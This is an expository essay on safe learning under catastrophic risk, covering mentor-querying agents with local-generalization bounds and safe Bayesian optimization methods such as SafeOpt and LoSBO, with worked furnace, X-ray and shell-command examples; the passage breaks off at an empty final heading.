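The agent in the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues combines an ordinary learner with a test for unfamiliar situations. The learner starts with equal weights on a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class. At each step it proposes an action at random, and each action's probability is proportional to the total weight of the policies that favour that action.

To correct these weights, the agent asks the mentor at random moments, with probability k/T on each step, where k is the expected number of such queries. After each of these answers, the learner divides by e (about 2.7) the weight of every policy that disagreed with the mentor. It ignores other answers because the agent asks for them mostly in unusual situations, whereas random queries give an unbiased estimate of how often each policy errs over the whole run.

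Before acting on a proposal, the agent applies the familiarity test. It keeps a record of every situation in which this test has made it ask the mentor, together with the mentor's action. It looks for the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor chose the *proposed* action. If that situation is farther away than a threshold ε, or if there is none, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor says, and adds the case to the record. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

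The agent should compare its proposed action only with cases where the operator took that same action. Suppose the operator opened a valve at 900 degrees and closed it at 910, and the agent now proposes opening it at 909. The nearest recorded case is one degree away, but the operator closed the valve there, so it doesn't support opening it. The nearest case where the operator opened the valve is nine degrees away, so an agent with a threshold of five degrees asks for help.

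### Mistakes times the cost of a mistake

Let M be the number of steps on which the learner proposes an action different from the mentor's. On all other steps, the agent does what the mentor would do and loses nothing.

On each of the M steps, the agent either asks, and so takes the mentor's action, or finds a recorded situation x′ within ε where the mentor took the proposed action. In the second case, the agent is doing in x what the mentor did in x′. By local generalization, this costs at most Lε in survival chance. The total harm is therefore at most MLε. A gap between two products of probabilities is no larger than the sum of the gaps between their factors, so

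$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t) \;\le\; M L\varepsilon .$$

If the learner makes 100 mistakes, L = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the agent's chance of survival is at most one percentage point lower than the mentor's.

The mentor's policy is in the known class, so some policy in the class never errs. If the learner received an answer on every one of the T steps, it would make only about d log T + 1/σ mistakes in expectation, where d is the dimension of the class. If it receives answers on only k steps, the bound is T/k times as large.

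Lowering ε makes each mistake less harmful but makes more situations unfamiliar. If the agent asks in two situations where the learner's proposal was right and the mentor's action was the same, those situations must be more than ε apart, since otherwise the earlier one would have made the later one familiar. A region of diameter D in n dimensions can hold only about $(D/\varepsilon)^n$ points that far apart. Situations where the proposal was wrong may be closer together, but there are at most M of them.

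### What the bounds amount to

Plaut and colleagues set $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The expected survival regret and the expected number of queries are then of order

$$L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T+\frac{1}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d+\frac{1}{\sigma}+D^n\right).$$

The terms in 1/σ drop out when the Littlestone dimension is finite. Regret and the share of steps with a query both go to zero as T grows, but the rate depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions. The table gives the values for a million steps with L, the hidden constants and the factors in brackets all set to 1.

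| Dimensions n | Threshold ε | Regret | Steps with a query | Steps needed for a regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

With two dimensions, the learner makes about ten mistakes, each with a loss of at most 0.01. With ten dimensions, it makes about two mistakes, but situations can count as similar even when they are more than a quarter of the space's diameter apart.

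These figures leave out the logarithm, which makes the bound look tighter than it is. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so with d = 1 the bound on regret in two dimensions is about 1.4. A probability cannot fall by more than 1, so this bound tells us nothing. With the logarithm included, guaranteeing a regret of 0.01 takes about 10²² steps. The bounds describe the worst case, and a real agent may do much better, but they don't provide a usable safety margin.

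Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear in T when n is large", and attribute this to the number of queries needed to cover an n-dimensional space. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded cases at the start. An agent whose situations fill only a thin part of the space would also meet fewer unfamiliar ones, but its designer would have to lower k as well to save many queries. Computation is also an obstacle, because the finite set of policies that approximates the class can have up to (41T)ᵈ members, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ for a million steps and d = 2.

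For situations with a single dimension, the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues has a simpler algorithm whose bound has no hidden constants. It divides the line into intervals of length 1/g and asks once in each interval that the agent visits. After T/g steps in the same interval, it splits the interval in half. One half still contains the earlier query, and the agent asks in the other half if it visits it. If the mentor's policy divides the line into at most K segments with one action each, then

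$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2LKT}{g^2}, \qquad \text{queries} \le (D+4)\,g .$$

Thresholds have K = 2. For a million steps on a line of length 1, with L = 1 and g = 31,600, the regret is at most 0.004 and the agent asks for advice on at most 16% of steps.

This works even against an adversary who chooses every situation. By repeatedly halving the range around the threshold, the adversary can force a mistake almost every time, as in the standard theory. But the mistakes happen closer and closer to the threshold, where local generalization makes them nearly harmless, so the total harm stays small even as the number of mistakes grows without limit. The 2024 paper leaves open whether a similar result holds for all classes of finite VC dimension.

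### From surviving to earning reward

The theory so far compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations, so regret does not include the harm from an early mistake that leads the agent into worse situations. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues uses the same algorithm to address this problem in Markov decision processes that may have infinitely many states and contain traps.

The agent never sees its payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them. The bound on survival regret, R, therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. This lets the proof replace survival with a different payoff, the probability that the next state belongs to some set X. Regret on this payoff measures how much less likely the agent's actions are than the mentor's to lead into X.

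On every step, the agent's and the mentor's chances of being in any given set of states differ by at most R, which follows from choosing the worst set for each step and adding up the differences. The agent is therefore at most R more likely than the mentor to be in Hell. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, being in different states lowers the agent's expected reward by at most R per step, or TR in total. Choosing different actions in the states it reaches lowers expected reward by at most another R in total, provided the rewards also satisfy local generalization. Together these losses give the earlier bound of (T + 1)R. If the rewards do not satisfy local generalization, the second loss is at most the expected number of mistakes, which is still small compared with T.

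Total reward regret is then of order $L\,T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}(d\log T+1/\sigma)$. In two dimensions, with the table's simplifications, the agent loses at most 0.1 per step on average over a million steps. Plaut and colleagues point out that a bound Ortner and Ryabko proved in 2012, for worlds where every error is recoverable, has the same exponent.

However, the extension needs a much stronger form of local generalization. Where the mentor switches between two actions, the survival model only requires them to be about equally safe, but a decision process requires them to lead to nearly the same distribution of next states. The inequality now limits the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of states.

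For example, suppose a driver passes obstacles on the left if they are slightly right of centre, and on the right if they are slightly left. When an obstacle is almost exactly in the centre, both choices may be equally safe, so the survival inequality can hold. But one choice puts the car in the left lane and the other puts it in the right lane, so the total variation distance between the results is 1 over an arbitrarily small difference in the obstacle's position, and no finite L works. An encoding could place the two kinds of obstacle far apart, but its designer would have to know where the driver switches sides, which is part of what the agent is supposed to learn.

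Smoothed inputs are also a demanding assumption in a decision process, because the world has to spread its next states widely. If each action has exactly one possible result, every state the agent can reach must have a baseline probability of at least σ, so the agent can reach at most 1/σ states. This loses the infinite state space that made the result attractive. Random disturbances make the assumption easier to satisfy, and the result still covers a deterministic world if the mentor's class has a finite Littlestone dimension.

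### The mentor's policy has to be in the class

The agent needs a class of policies that includes the mentor's, but it does not need a list of possible worlds. If the mentor's policy is missing, no policy in the class is always right, and the bound on mistakes no longer holds. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption realizability, as Bayesian statisticians do.

Requiring the policy class to contain the mentor's policy is a weaker assumption than requiring the prior to contain the true world. A policy specifies only what the mentor does in each situation, not how a furnace works, and the class can contain uncountably many policies. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but must follow one fixed, deterministic policy. An operator who sometimes vents the furnace at 905 degrees and sometimes doesn't, depending on how tired he is, fits no such policy unless the description of the situation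 includes his tiredness.

The guarantee can become useless even if the best policy in the class rarely disagrees with the mentor. Suppose they disagree on one step in a thousand. Over a million steps, an agent that follows this policy will propose about 1,000 wrong actions. In two dimensions, with L = 1, each may reduce the chance of survival by up to 0.01. The bound on total harm is then 10, which is uninformative because a probability is at most 1. The bound also gets worse over longer jobs, because the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T while ε shrinks only as $T^{-1/3}$. The designer could choose a smaller ε, but limiting the total harm from 1,000 mistakes to 0.01 would require an ε of 0.00001. The packing argument then allows about ten billion unfamiliar situations, far more than the million steps.

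For the same reason, Plaut and colleagues cannot use the general-purpose learners that work without realizability. These learners' regret against the best policy in the class typically grows like √T, which allows 1,000 extra mistakes in a million steps even if they get an answer on every step.

A larger class is more likely to include the mentor, but it can also have a larger dimension d, and regret is proportional to d. In the two-dimensional case, multiplying d by 1,000 means the job must be about 10¹⁸ times longer for the same bound. The dimension is defined for two actions. With more actions, the agent runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each one to predict whether the mentor would choose it, and the bounds grow in proportion to the number of actions.

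### Abstaining instead of asking

All of this requires a mentor who answers immediately and can be trusted in the situations the agent reaches. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues leaves cautious learning without a mentor to future work, and mentions learning from bad but non-catastrophic experiences as one possibility. For example, someone who has had serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards. The current model does not allow this, since the agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

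*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), of which Plaut is a co-first author, studies abstention in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. Rewards are unbounded, so a single loss can be arbitrarily large.

Other recent work measures how much a learner loses by abstaining in prediction problems. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies a setting where some inputs come from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know, an adversary inserts others, and the learner may decline to predict. Plaut and colleagues' agent, by contrast, must know the baseline distribution when its inputs are smoothed, because it uses that distribution to build its finite set of policies.

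The paper proves that for any α between 0 and 1, every learner must make either about $T^\alpha$ mistakes or about $T^{1-\alpha}$ unnecessary abstentions over T steps against some adversary. With α = ¼, a million steps and constants set to 1, that means about 32 mistakes or about 32,000 unnecessary abstentions. If any mistake could be fatal, the learner would have to keep mistakes below one, and some adversary could then force it to abstain unnecessarily a number of times proportional to T. Local generalization avoids this problem by limiting the harm from most mistakes.

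*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) gives algorithms that are optimal, up to constant factors, against adversaries who fix the whole sequence in advance. The algorithms work even if the learner finds out the right answer only when it makes a prediction. A mentor does the reverse, giving the answer when the learner asks instead of acting. Without a mentor's advice, the learner discovers its errors by making them, which is reasonable when a mistake is a wrong label but unacceptable when it is a cracked furnace.

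An agent without a mentor also needs an action that it knows to be harmless, and abstaining is not always harmless. A furnace controller that does nothing while the pressure is rising can cause an accident, and a surgical robot cannot safely stop halfway through an operation.

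## Kernel norms and Lipschitz constants in safe optimization

An engineer tuning a furnace usually knows a few safe settings and wants to find out whether a slightly different fuel flow would do better. Safe optimization starts from such settings and moves outwards in small steps. It doesn't need to ask a mentor, but it must measure how close each trial came to danger, a measurement the agent of Plaut and colleagues never receives. It also needs an upper bound on how fast the safety margin can shrink from one setting to the next.

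### Outwards from what already works

The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. An unknown function f gives the performance of each setting x, and any performance below a threshold h counts as unsafe. Each trial returns f(x) plus random noise. The algorithm looks for the setting with the highest f(x) without ever trying an unsafe one. In the examples here h is 0, so f(x) is the safety margin. Researchers have used SafeOpt and its descendants to tune drone controllers and deep brain stimulation.

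For every setting, SafeOpt keeps a lower estimate $\ell_t(x)$ and an upper estimate $u_t(x)$, which together should enclose the true value. It declares a new setting x′ safe if some setting x that it has already declared safe satisfies

$$\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \;\ge\; h,$$

where L is a Lipschitz constant for f and d is the distance between the settings. Among the safe settings, it considers those that might turn out to be the best and those whose trial might enlarge the safe set, and it tries the one with the widest gap between its two estimates.

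If the estimates and L are right, the safe set never includes an unsafe setting, because the true margin at x is at least $\ell_t(x)$ and can fall by at most L times the distance from x to x′. Every trial in the run is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a constraint bound, which is an absolute kind of guarantee. The search can expand only through safe settings, so it cannot reach a better setting on the far side of a dangerous region.

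### How a few trials become estimates

SafeOpt gets its estimates from Gaussian process regression, which predicts a function's value at one input from its values at similar inputs. A kernel k(x, x′) defines how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, $\exp(-r^2/2a^2)$, where r is the distance between the inputs and a is a length scale. With a length scale of 20 degrees, two furnace temperatures 4 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.98, and two 100 degrees apart have a similarity of almost zero.

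After t trials with results $y_t$, the prediction at x and its uncertainty are

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^{\top}(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}y_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^{\top}(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}k_t(x).$$

Here $K_t$ holds the similarities among the tried settings, $k_t(x)$ holds their similarities to x, and λ is the assumed noise variance. Suppose one noiseless trial gave the result y. At a setting with similarity 0.98 to the tried setting, the prediction is 0.98y and σ is about 0.2. At a setting with similarity 0, the prediction is 0 and σ is 1, so the trial gives no information about that setting.

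The estimates are $\mu_t(x) \pm \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)$, and everything depends on the multiplier $\beta_t$. SafeOpt's theory treats f as one fixed, unknown function (not as a random draw from the Gaussian process, which is the Bayesian reading) and assumes that its kernel norm is at most B. For a function built as a weighted sum of kernels, $f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i k(x,x_i)$, the squared norm is $\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$. The estimates then enclose f at every setting and on every round, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

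$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\left(I+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right)+2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\,,$$

where R measures the size of the noise. The formula goes back to a 2013 doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, and it is tighter than the one in the original SafeOpt paper.

The square-root term accounts for the noise and B accounts for the function itself, and B usually matters far more. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) ran tests with R and λ both equal to 0.01 and δ at 1%. After 20 trials at those values, the noise term is at most about 1, while the test functions had a norm of 10. More trials shrink σ near the settings tried, but B stays at the value the designer chose at the start.

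### The kernel's own distance

The norm bound also works as a Lipschitz constant. The functions that a kernel can describe form a space, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), in which each function is a vector and its norm is its length. Each setting x has a vector of its own, k(·, x), and the value f(x) is the inner product of f with that vector. The difference between two values is then

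$$f(x)-f(x') = \big\langle f,\; k(\cdot,x)-k(\cdot,x')\big\rangle .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. It follows that

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \;\le\; \|f\|_k\, d_k(x,x'), \qquad d_k(x,x')=\sqrt{k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x')}\,.$$

A function whose norm is at most B therefore changes between two inputs by at most B times their distance $d_k$, which the kernel defines. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses this inequality to drop SafeOpt's separate Lipschitz constant. The inequality also explains the minimum norm of 10 in the opening section's example, where a function changed by 2 between inputs 0.2 apart in kernel distance.

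For the squared exponential kernel, bounding the norm is a stronger assumption than bounding the slope. Because $d_k$ is at most r/a, a norm of at most B guarantees an ordinary Lipschitz constant of at most B/a, but a bounded Lipschitz constant does not guarantee a finite norm. Suppose a furnace's margin falls by 0.1 per degree up to 900 degrees and then levels off. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.1, but its graph has a corner at 900 degrees, and only functions that are smooth everywhere have a finite norm under this kernel. Smooth functions can approximate this margin arbitrarily closely, but their norms grow without limit as the approximation improves.

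To see what happens when B is wrong, suppose the length scale is 20 degrees and the designer believes the norm is at most 2. A noiseless trial at 900 degrees shows a margin of 0.5. Under that bound, the margin can shrink by at most twice the kernel distance, so it stays non-negative out to a kernel distance of 0.25, or about 5 degrees. The designer therefore counts everything from about 895 to 905 degrees as safe.

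If the true norm is 10, danger can begin at a kernel distance of 0.05, or 1 degree away. A function with a norm of 10.003 does fall from 0.5 to 0 over that distance, so the bound is nearly tight. A trial at 904 degrees would look comfortably safe but could destroy the furnace. The trial at 900 degrees could not have exposed the mistake, because functions of norm 2 and norm 10 can both take the value 0.5 there.

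### Why engineers cannot supply the bound

Fiedler and colleagues searched the mathematical literature for a way to derive B from what an engineer would know, and found none. The norm has many exact descriptions. Some define it as the largest of a family of lower bounds, each calculated from the function's values at finitely many points. These bounds require exact values of the unknown function, and any finite number of points still gives only a lower bound on the norm. For many kernels, the norm is a weighted total over the function's frequencies, with the highest frequencies weighted most heavily. This helps explain what the norm penalizes, but to calculate it an engineer would have to quantify every frequency component of the furnace's response, including those too fine to measure.

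Much of machine learning doesn't have this difficulty. The standard theory of support vector machines, for example, requires the target to be in the right space of functions but doesn't require anyone to know its norm. SafeOpt needs a numerical bound on that norm before the first trial.

Choosing a very large B to be safe does not work well either. The confidence intervals become so wide that no new setting clears the safety threshold, so the search never gets past its starting settings. It is also hard to say what counts as very large, because nobody has a good sense of B's typical size.

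The norm depends on the kernel as well as the function. The same furnace's response function has a larger norm under a longer length scale, because the kernel then penalizes rapid variation more heavily. Under a squared exponential kernel, the function may have no finite norm. Even if a designer gets B right for one length scale, it will be wrong for another.

### How often the safety limit broke

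As far as Fiedler and colleagues could tell, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced $\beta_t$ with a rule of thumb, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4. The theorem no longer applies after this substitution. To test whether the substitution also causes accidents, they generated 100 random functions of one variable with a norm of 10 and set a threshold that made part of each function's range unsafe. They then ran each algorithm 10,000 times per function, with fresh noise and 20 trials in each run.

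In the table, performance is the function's value at the setting the algorithm estimates to be best, scaled so that 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's maximum.

| Version | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, constant multiplier of 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
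| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only algorithm | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

In the row for B = 2.5, the guarantee fails even though the average failure rate is under 1%, as the designers asked. The theorem guarantees 99% safety for *each* function, and on one of them the algorithm failed more than 13% of the time. The rate for each function matters because an engineer has only one furnace and can't average over a hundred.

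With the correct bound B, none of a million runs had a violation, but nearly a third never started. Doubling B raised that share to more than two thirds. The formula is therefore cautious when B is correct, and it leaves little room for error in B in either direction.

The algorithm also made unsafe trials when the researchers gave it a length scale four times too long. The paper reports violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst function. One of these figures must be a mistake, since the worst function's violation rate cannot be lower than the average, but both are far above the promised 1%.

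These are synthetic functions, and engineers have reported many successes with SafeOpt on real machines. Fiedler and colleagues accept that. In their view, SafeOpt as used in practice behaves cautiously, which is useful, but does not enforce a hard limit.

### Leaving the norm out

Their own remedy, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant L and noise that never exceeds a known size E. After a trial at $x_t$ with result $y_t$, it adds to the safe set every setting x for which

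$$y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x) \;\ge\; h .$$

The guarantee follows because the true value at $x_t$ is at least $y_t - E$, and the true value at x is lower by at most L times the distance between them. If the furnace's measured margin is 0.5, the noise is at most 0.01 and L is 0.1 per degree, then everything within 4.9 degrees is safe. The guarantee involves no probability δ, so it is certain if the two assumptions are true. The same argument works if the limit on change is any increasing function of distance.

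LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but a bad model can now only waste trials, not make them unsafe. The user can therefore set the multiplier $\beta_t$ freely. In the experiments it was 2, the same value that made SafeOpt unsafe, and Fiedler and colleagues think the resulting over-optimism is why LoSBO outperformed even SafeOpt with the correct norm.

They also set E to twice the real noise limit. Near the threshold, noise can push the reading for a safe setting below h, and an operator who saw this might trigger an unnecessary emergency stop.

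SafeOpt provably approaches the best setting it can safely reach, under conditions on the kernel. That proof doesn't apply to LoSBO, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore in some odd cases. Like SafeOpt, LoSBO has to check a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by searching inside the balls that make up the safe set. It did slightly worse than LoSBO in one dimension, and the researchers ran it on test functions with up to ten dimensions.

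The source of L matters more for catastrophic risk. The researchers measured the steepest slope of each true function on a fine grid and added 10%. SafeOpt got the same help, so the comparison is fair, but LoSBO's perfect record doesn't show whether an engineer could have supplied L. If the true slope is five times the assumed one, the certified range is about five times too wide, as with the norm.

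*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a short paper for control engineers, says that a Lipschitz constant L can come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and that practitioners have to judge this case by case. Tokmak and colleagues reply that L and the noise limit are usually unknown as well, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. I think both are right. L is a slope, in units such as margin per degree, so engineers can argue about its value in a way they can't for the norm, but that doesn't mean they know it.

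### Estimating the norm from the trials

Another response is to estimate B from the data. The norm of a Gaussian process fit is computable and approaches the true norm as trials accumulate evenly over the range. But it approaches from below, and underestimating the norm is dangerous because the algorithm may then treat unsafe points as safe.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) correct for this in *PACSBO*. They train a neural network on artificial functions whose norms are known, and it predicts the true norm from the norm of the fit and the density of the trials. The algorithm then generates many random functions that pass through the observed results, up to noise, and raises the prediction if it doesn't exceed their average norm plus an allowance for sampling error. For an example function of norm 1, the check required a prediction of at least 5.71 after 5 trials, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after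 50.

PACSBO replaces the guess at B with an assumption that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the real one. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, especially when the true norm is large, the trials are few and the random functions have coefficients from too narrow a range. In one test, they deliberately made the range too narrow for a function of norm 2. SafeOpt with B = 0.4 made unsafe trials and PACSBO did not, although PACSBO's formal bound gave little assurance in that setting. PACSBO also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 15 trials without a failure. They leave a proof of safety to future work.

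The 2025 paper by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues gives a proof under a different assumption, that the norms of the real function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The algorithm can sort 1,000 random functions by norm, discard some of the largest, and use the largest remaining norm as B. With the paper's settings, this B is high enough with probability at least 90%, at 99% confidence. After allowing another 1% for noise, the whole run is guaranteed to be safe with probability about 89%. A designer can require a higher probability, but this makes B larger and exploration slower.

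The proof that this holds over a whole run appears to have a gap. It keeps the smallest estimate of B found so far, but each estimate may have up to a 10% chance of being too low, and the smallest of several can be too low more often than any one of them.

In tests, the method underestimated the norm for only 2 of 200 random functions, but these were generated by much the same procedure as the random functions inside the algorithm, so the assumption was nearly true by construction. On a function of norm 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with B = 1 and missed the best setting with B = 25, while the new method stayed safe and found it. Better evidence comes from six simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, where no such procedure generated the function. The method improved the controller in all six without an unsafe trial, while SafeOpt with a low B crashed the lander. The method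 also made only safe trials in 30 iterations on a real pendulum. These runs show that the method is practical, but they are too short to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster from no risk.

Tokmak and colleagues concede the main philosophical point: "we essentially are in the Bayesian setting". The real function is a single draw from a distribution that nobody can sample, so the random functions amount to a prior over what it might be. The designer now guesses what kind of function is likely, rather than guessing one number.

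No estimator can avoid some guess of this sort. Given any function that fits a finite set of noiseless trials, we can add a narrow dip that is zero at every tried setting and deep between two of them. The new function fits the data equally well, but its norm and steepest slope can be arbitrarily large. The data therefore give a lower limit on roughness and never an upper one. Trials at 900 and 910 degrees that both show a margin of 0.5 are compatible with a furnace that fails at 905. More trials narrow the gaps but don't close them, and a safe algorithm can't close the gaps that matter, because it must stay out of places it has not yet certified, which may well be the roughest. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its state by a fixed number at each step. It settles down if the number is 0.9999 and blows up if it is 1.0001. They use this to argue for estimating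 a separate, smaller norm in each region around the tried settings, which does speed up exploration. But trials on the stable side give very little information about the drop at the edge, which the search is approaching.

### Counting failures instead

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, drop roughness assumptions entirely. Conformal prediction methods adjust a model's error bars according to how often they have been wrong. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, keeps a tally that rises after each unsafe trial and falls a little after each safe one. A higher tally increases the multiplier $\beta_t$, which shrinks the safe set. When the tally reaches 1, the multiplier becomes infinite and the algorithm returns to the settings known to be safe at the start until the tally falls.

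This algorithm works for any safety function, however jagged, and needs neither B nor L. It guarantees that the fraction of unsafe trials stays below a nonzero limit that the designer chooses. If the safety readings are noisy, the guarantee holds with a chosen probability. With a limit of 5%, a run of 1,000 trials may include 50 unsafe ones. That is reasonable for a company that screens candidate drugs and wants few of them to show side effects, which is the example Zhang and colleagues give. It does not protect a furnace that can explode, because the algorithm becomes more careful only after an unsafe trial, and the first unsafe trial could cause the explosion.

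## Does the risk of catastrophe vary smoothly?

To prevent that first accident without a list of possible worlds, an algorithm has to assume that risk changes gradually. For an agent that learns from a mentor, there must be an encoding of situations in which risk does change gradually and in which the agent can measure distances. The constant L must also be small enough that copying what the mentor did in the nearest recorded case is still safe. All these conditions must continue to hold while the agent works.

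### A spot on an X-ray and a line of text

Many physical risks look gradual to an observer even if they actually jump, because measurements are imprecise. In the X-ray example of Plaut and colleagues, suppose that the danger of leaving a spot untreated jumps by ten percentage points at 3 mm, and that the scan measures size with a typical error of 0.5 mm. A spot that measures 3.1 mm may well be 2.8 mm across, and one that measures 3 mm may be 3.3 mm. If the errors follow a normal distribution and spots of all sizes near 3 mm are equally common, the danger rises by at most 0.8 percentage points between measurements of 3 mm and 3.1 mm. Taking the safest course for one spot and following it for the other then adds at most 1.6 points of risk. Payoffs in this theory are probabilities given what the agent observes, so measurement error makes the assumption that risk varies smoothly more plausible.

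A computer reads its input exactly, so changing one letter of a command can reverse its effect. On Unix systems, `tar xf backup.tar data` restores a folder called "data" from a backup, while `tar cf backup.tar data` overwrites the backup with the folder's current contents. If the folder is damaged and the backup is the only good copy, the second command permanently destroys that copy.

Suppose an agent reviews such commands and can approve or refuse each one. The administrator, acting as mentor, has approved the first. If distance is the share of characters that differ, the second command is 1/22 away from the first. Approving it is fatal and refusing it is safe, so L must be at least 22. In a script of 10,000 characters, one wrong letter could require an L of 10,000, so no single L covers scripts of every length.

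The designer could make the commands the agent's actions instead of part of its situation. Local generalization compares situations and assumes nothing about similar actions, so the agent would never treat approval of one command as approval of a similar one. But Plaut and colleagues' bounds grow in proportion to the number of actions, and there are about 3 × 10⁴³ strings of 22 printable characters. The approach therefore works for an agent that chooses from a short list of commands, but hardly for one that writes its own.

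### The encoding that always works

Plaut and colleagues' reply about the X-ray applies here too: a good encoding would place the two commands far apart because their effects differ. They add in their 2024 paper that it is enough for at least one encoding to satisfy the inequality.

But such an encoding exists for every possible world, so claiming that one exists rules nothing out. One such encoding puts all the situations in which the mentor takes the same action at a single point, and puts the points for different actions one unit apart. Copying the mentor's action between situations at the same point adds no risk, because the mentor would take that action in both. Copying it from one point to another raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 1, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1. So local generalization holds with L = 1, however abruptly risk changes and whatever the mentor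 does.

Local generalization helps the agent only if it has access to the distances. In the encoding just described, the distance between a new situation and a recorded one shows whether the mentor would act the same way in both, so an agent that could compute it would hardly need the mentor again after seeing each action once. In the example with the secret section, where any departure from the mentor is fatal, this encoding also satisfies local generalization, but the agent knows only positions along the line, so it almost certainly dies.

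The reply does make one premise true by definition, and the argument then depends entirely on the distance measure. The reply still has some value. Plaut and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar situations is difficult but more tractable than constructing a suitable encoding. People often notice that something looks odd before they can say which feature is wrong.

Overstating distances is also less harmful than understating them. If the agent mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, it wastes a query. If the measure understates distances, but never by more than a factor of ten, the guarantee still holds with an L ten times larger. The guarantee fails when the measure puts almost no distance between two situations that call for different actions.

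In a job of a million steps in two dimensions, with the simplifications used earlier, the learner proposes about ten wrong actions. If the measure passes one in twenty of these as familiar, and each one it passes is fatal, the agent has a 40% chance of catastrophe. To reduce that chance to 1%, the measure must pass only about one wrong action in a thousand.

### The constant the agent never uses

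The agent's threshold for asking is $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$, which depends only on the length of the job and the number of dimensions. If the situations and the operator's answers are the same, the agent behaves the same way with a furnace where L = 1 as with one where L = 1,000. But a wrong proposal that passes the familiarity test can do up to 1,000 times as much harm in the second furnace.

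The theorem does not need a value for L because the bound goes to zero as T grows for any fixed L, but L determines how long that takes. In two dimensions the bound falls as $T^{-1/6}$, so an L ten times larger requires a job a million times longer to reach the same bound. The command reviewer's L of 22 requires a job about 110 million times longer than an L of 1 would.

A designer who chooses the units of measurement also chooses, perhaps without noticing, how much harm a single mistake may do. With one dimension and a million steps, the threshold is 0.001. If spot sizes are recorded in millimetres, 3 and 3.1 are a hundred thresholds apart, and the agent asks the doctor. In metres, the same spots are 0.0001 apart, well inside the threshold, and the agent treats them alike. Switching from millimetres to metres multiplies L by 1,000 but leaves the threshold unchanged.

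When the number of situations is finite, some L always exists, so assuming that one exists rules nothing out. For example, a pressure sensor might have 65,536 possible readings, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Neighbouring readings are 1/65,535 apart and payoffs never differ by more than 1, so L = 65,535 satisfies the inequality for any risk, even if the right action alternates from each reading to the next. With that L, the theorem limits the harm of a single mistake only once the threshold is smaller than the gap between readings, which takes more than four billion steps. By then every new reading counts as unfamiliar, and the agent copies the mentor only at readings where it has already asked. It is memorizing, and the assumption of gradual risk does not help it. Every digital agent has finitely many possible inputs, so for real systems the question is how large L is.

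In many dimensions, L must be very small for the guarantee to be strong. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the threshold is about 0.28 in a space of diameter 1, so L must be below about 0.0035 for a single mistake to add at most a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. But no two situations are more than 1 apart, so copying the mentor's action from any situation to any other would then add at most 0.35 points. The guarantee is therefore strong only when almost everything the mentor does is almost safe everywhere. A smaller threshold would allow a larger L, but the agent would ask the mentor for help far more often.

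### When an old approval goes bad

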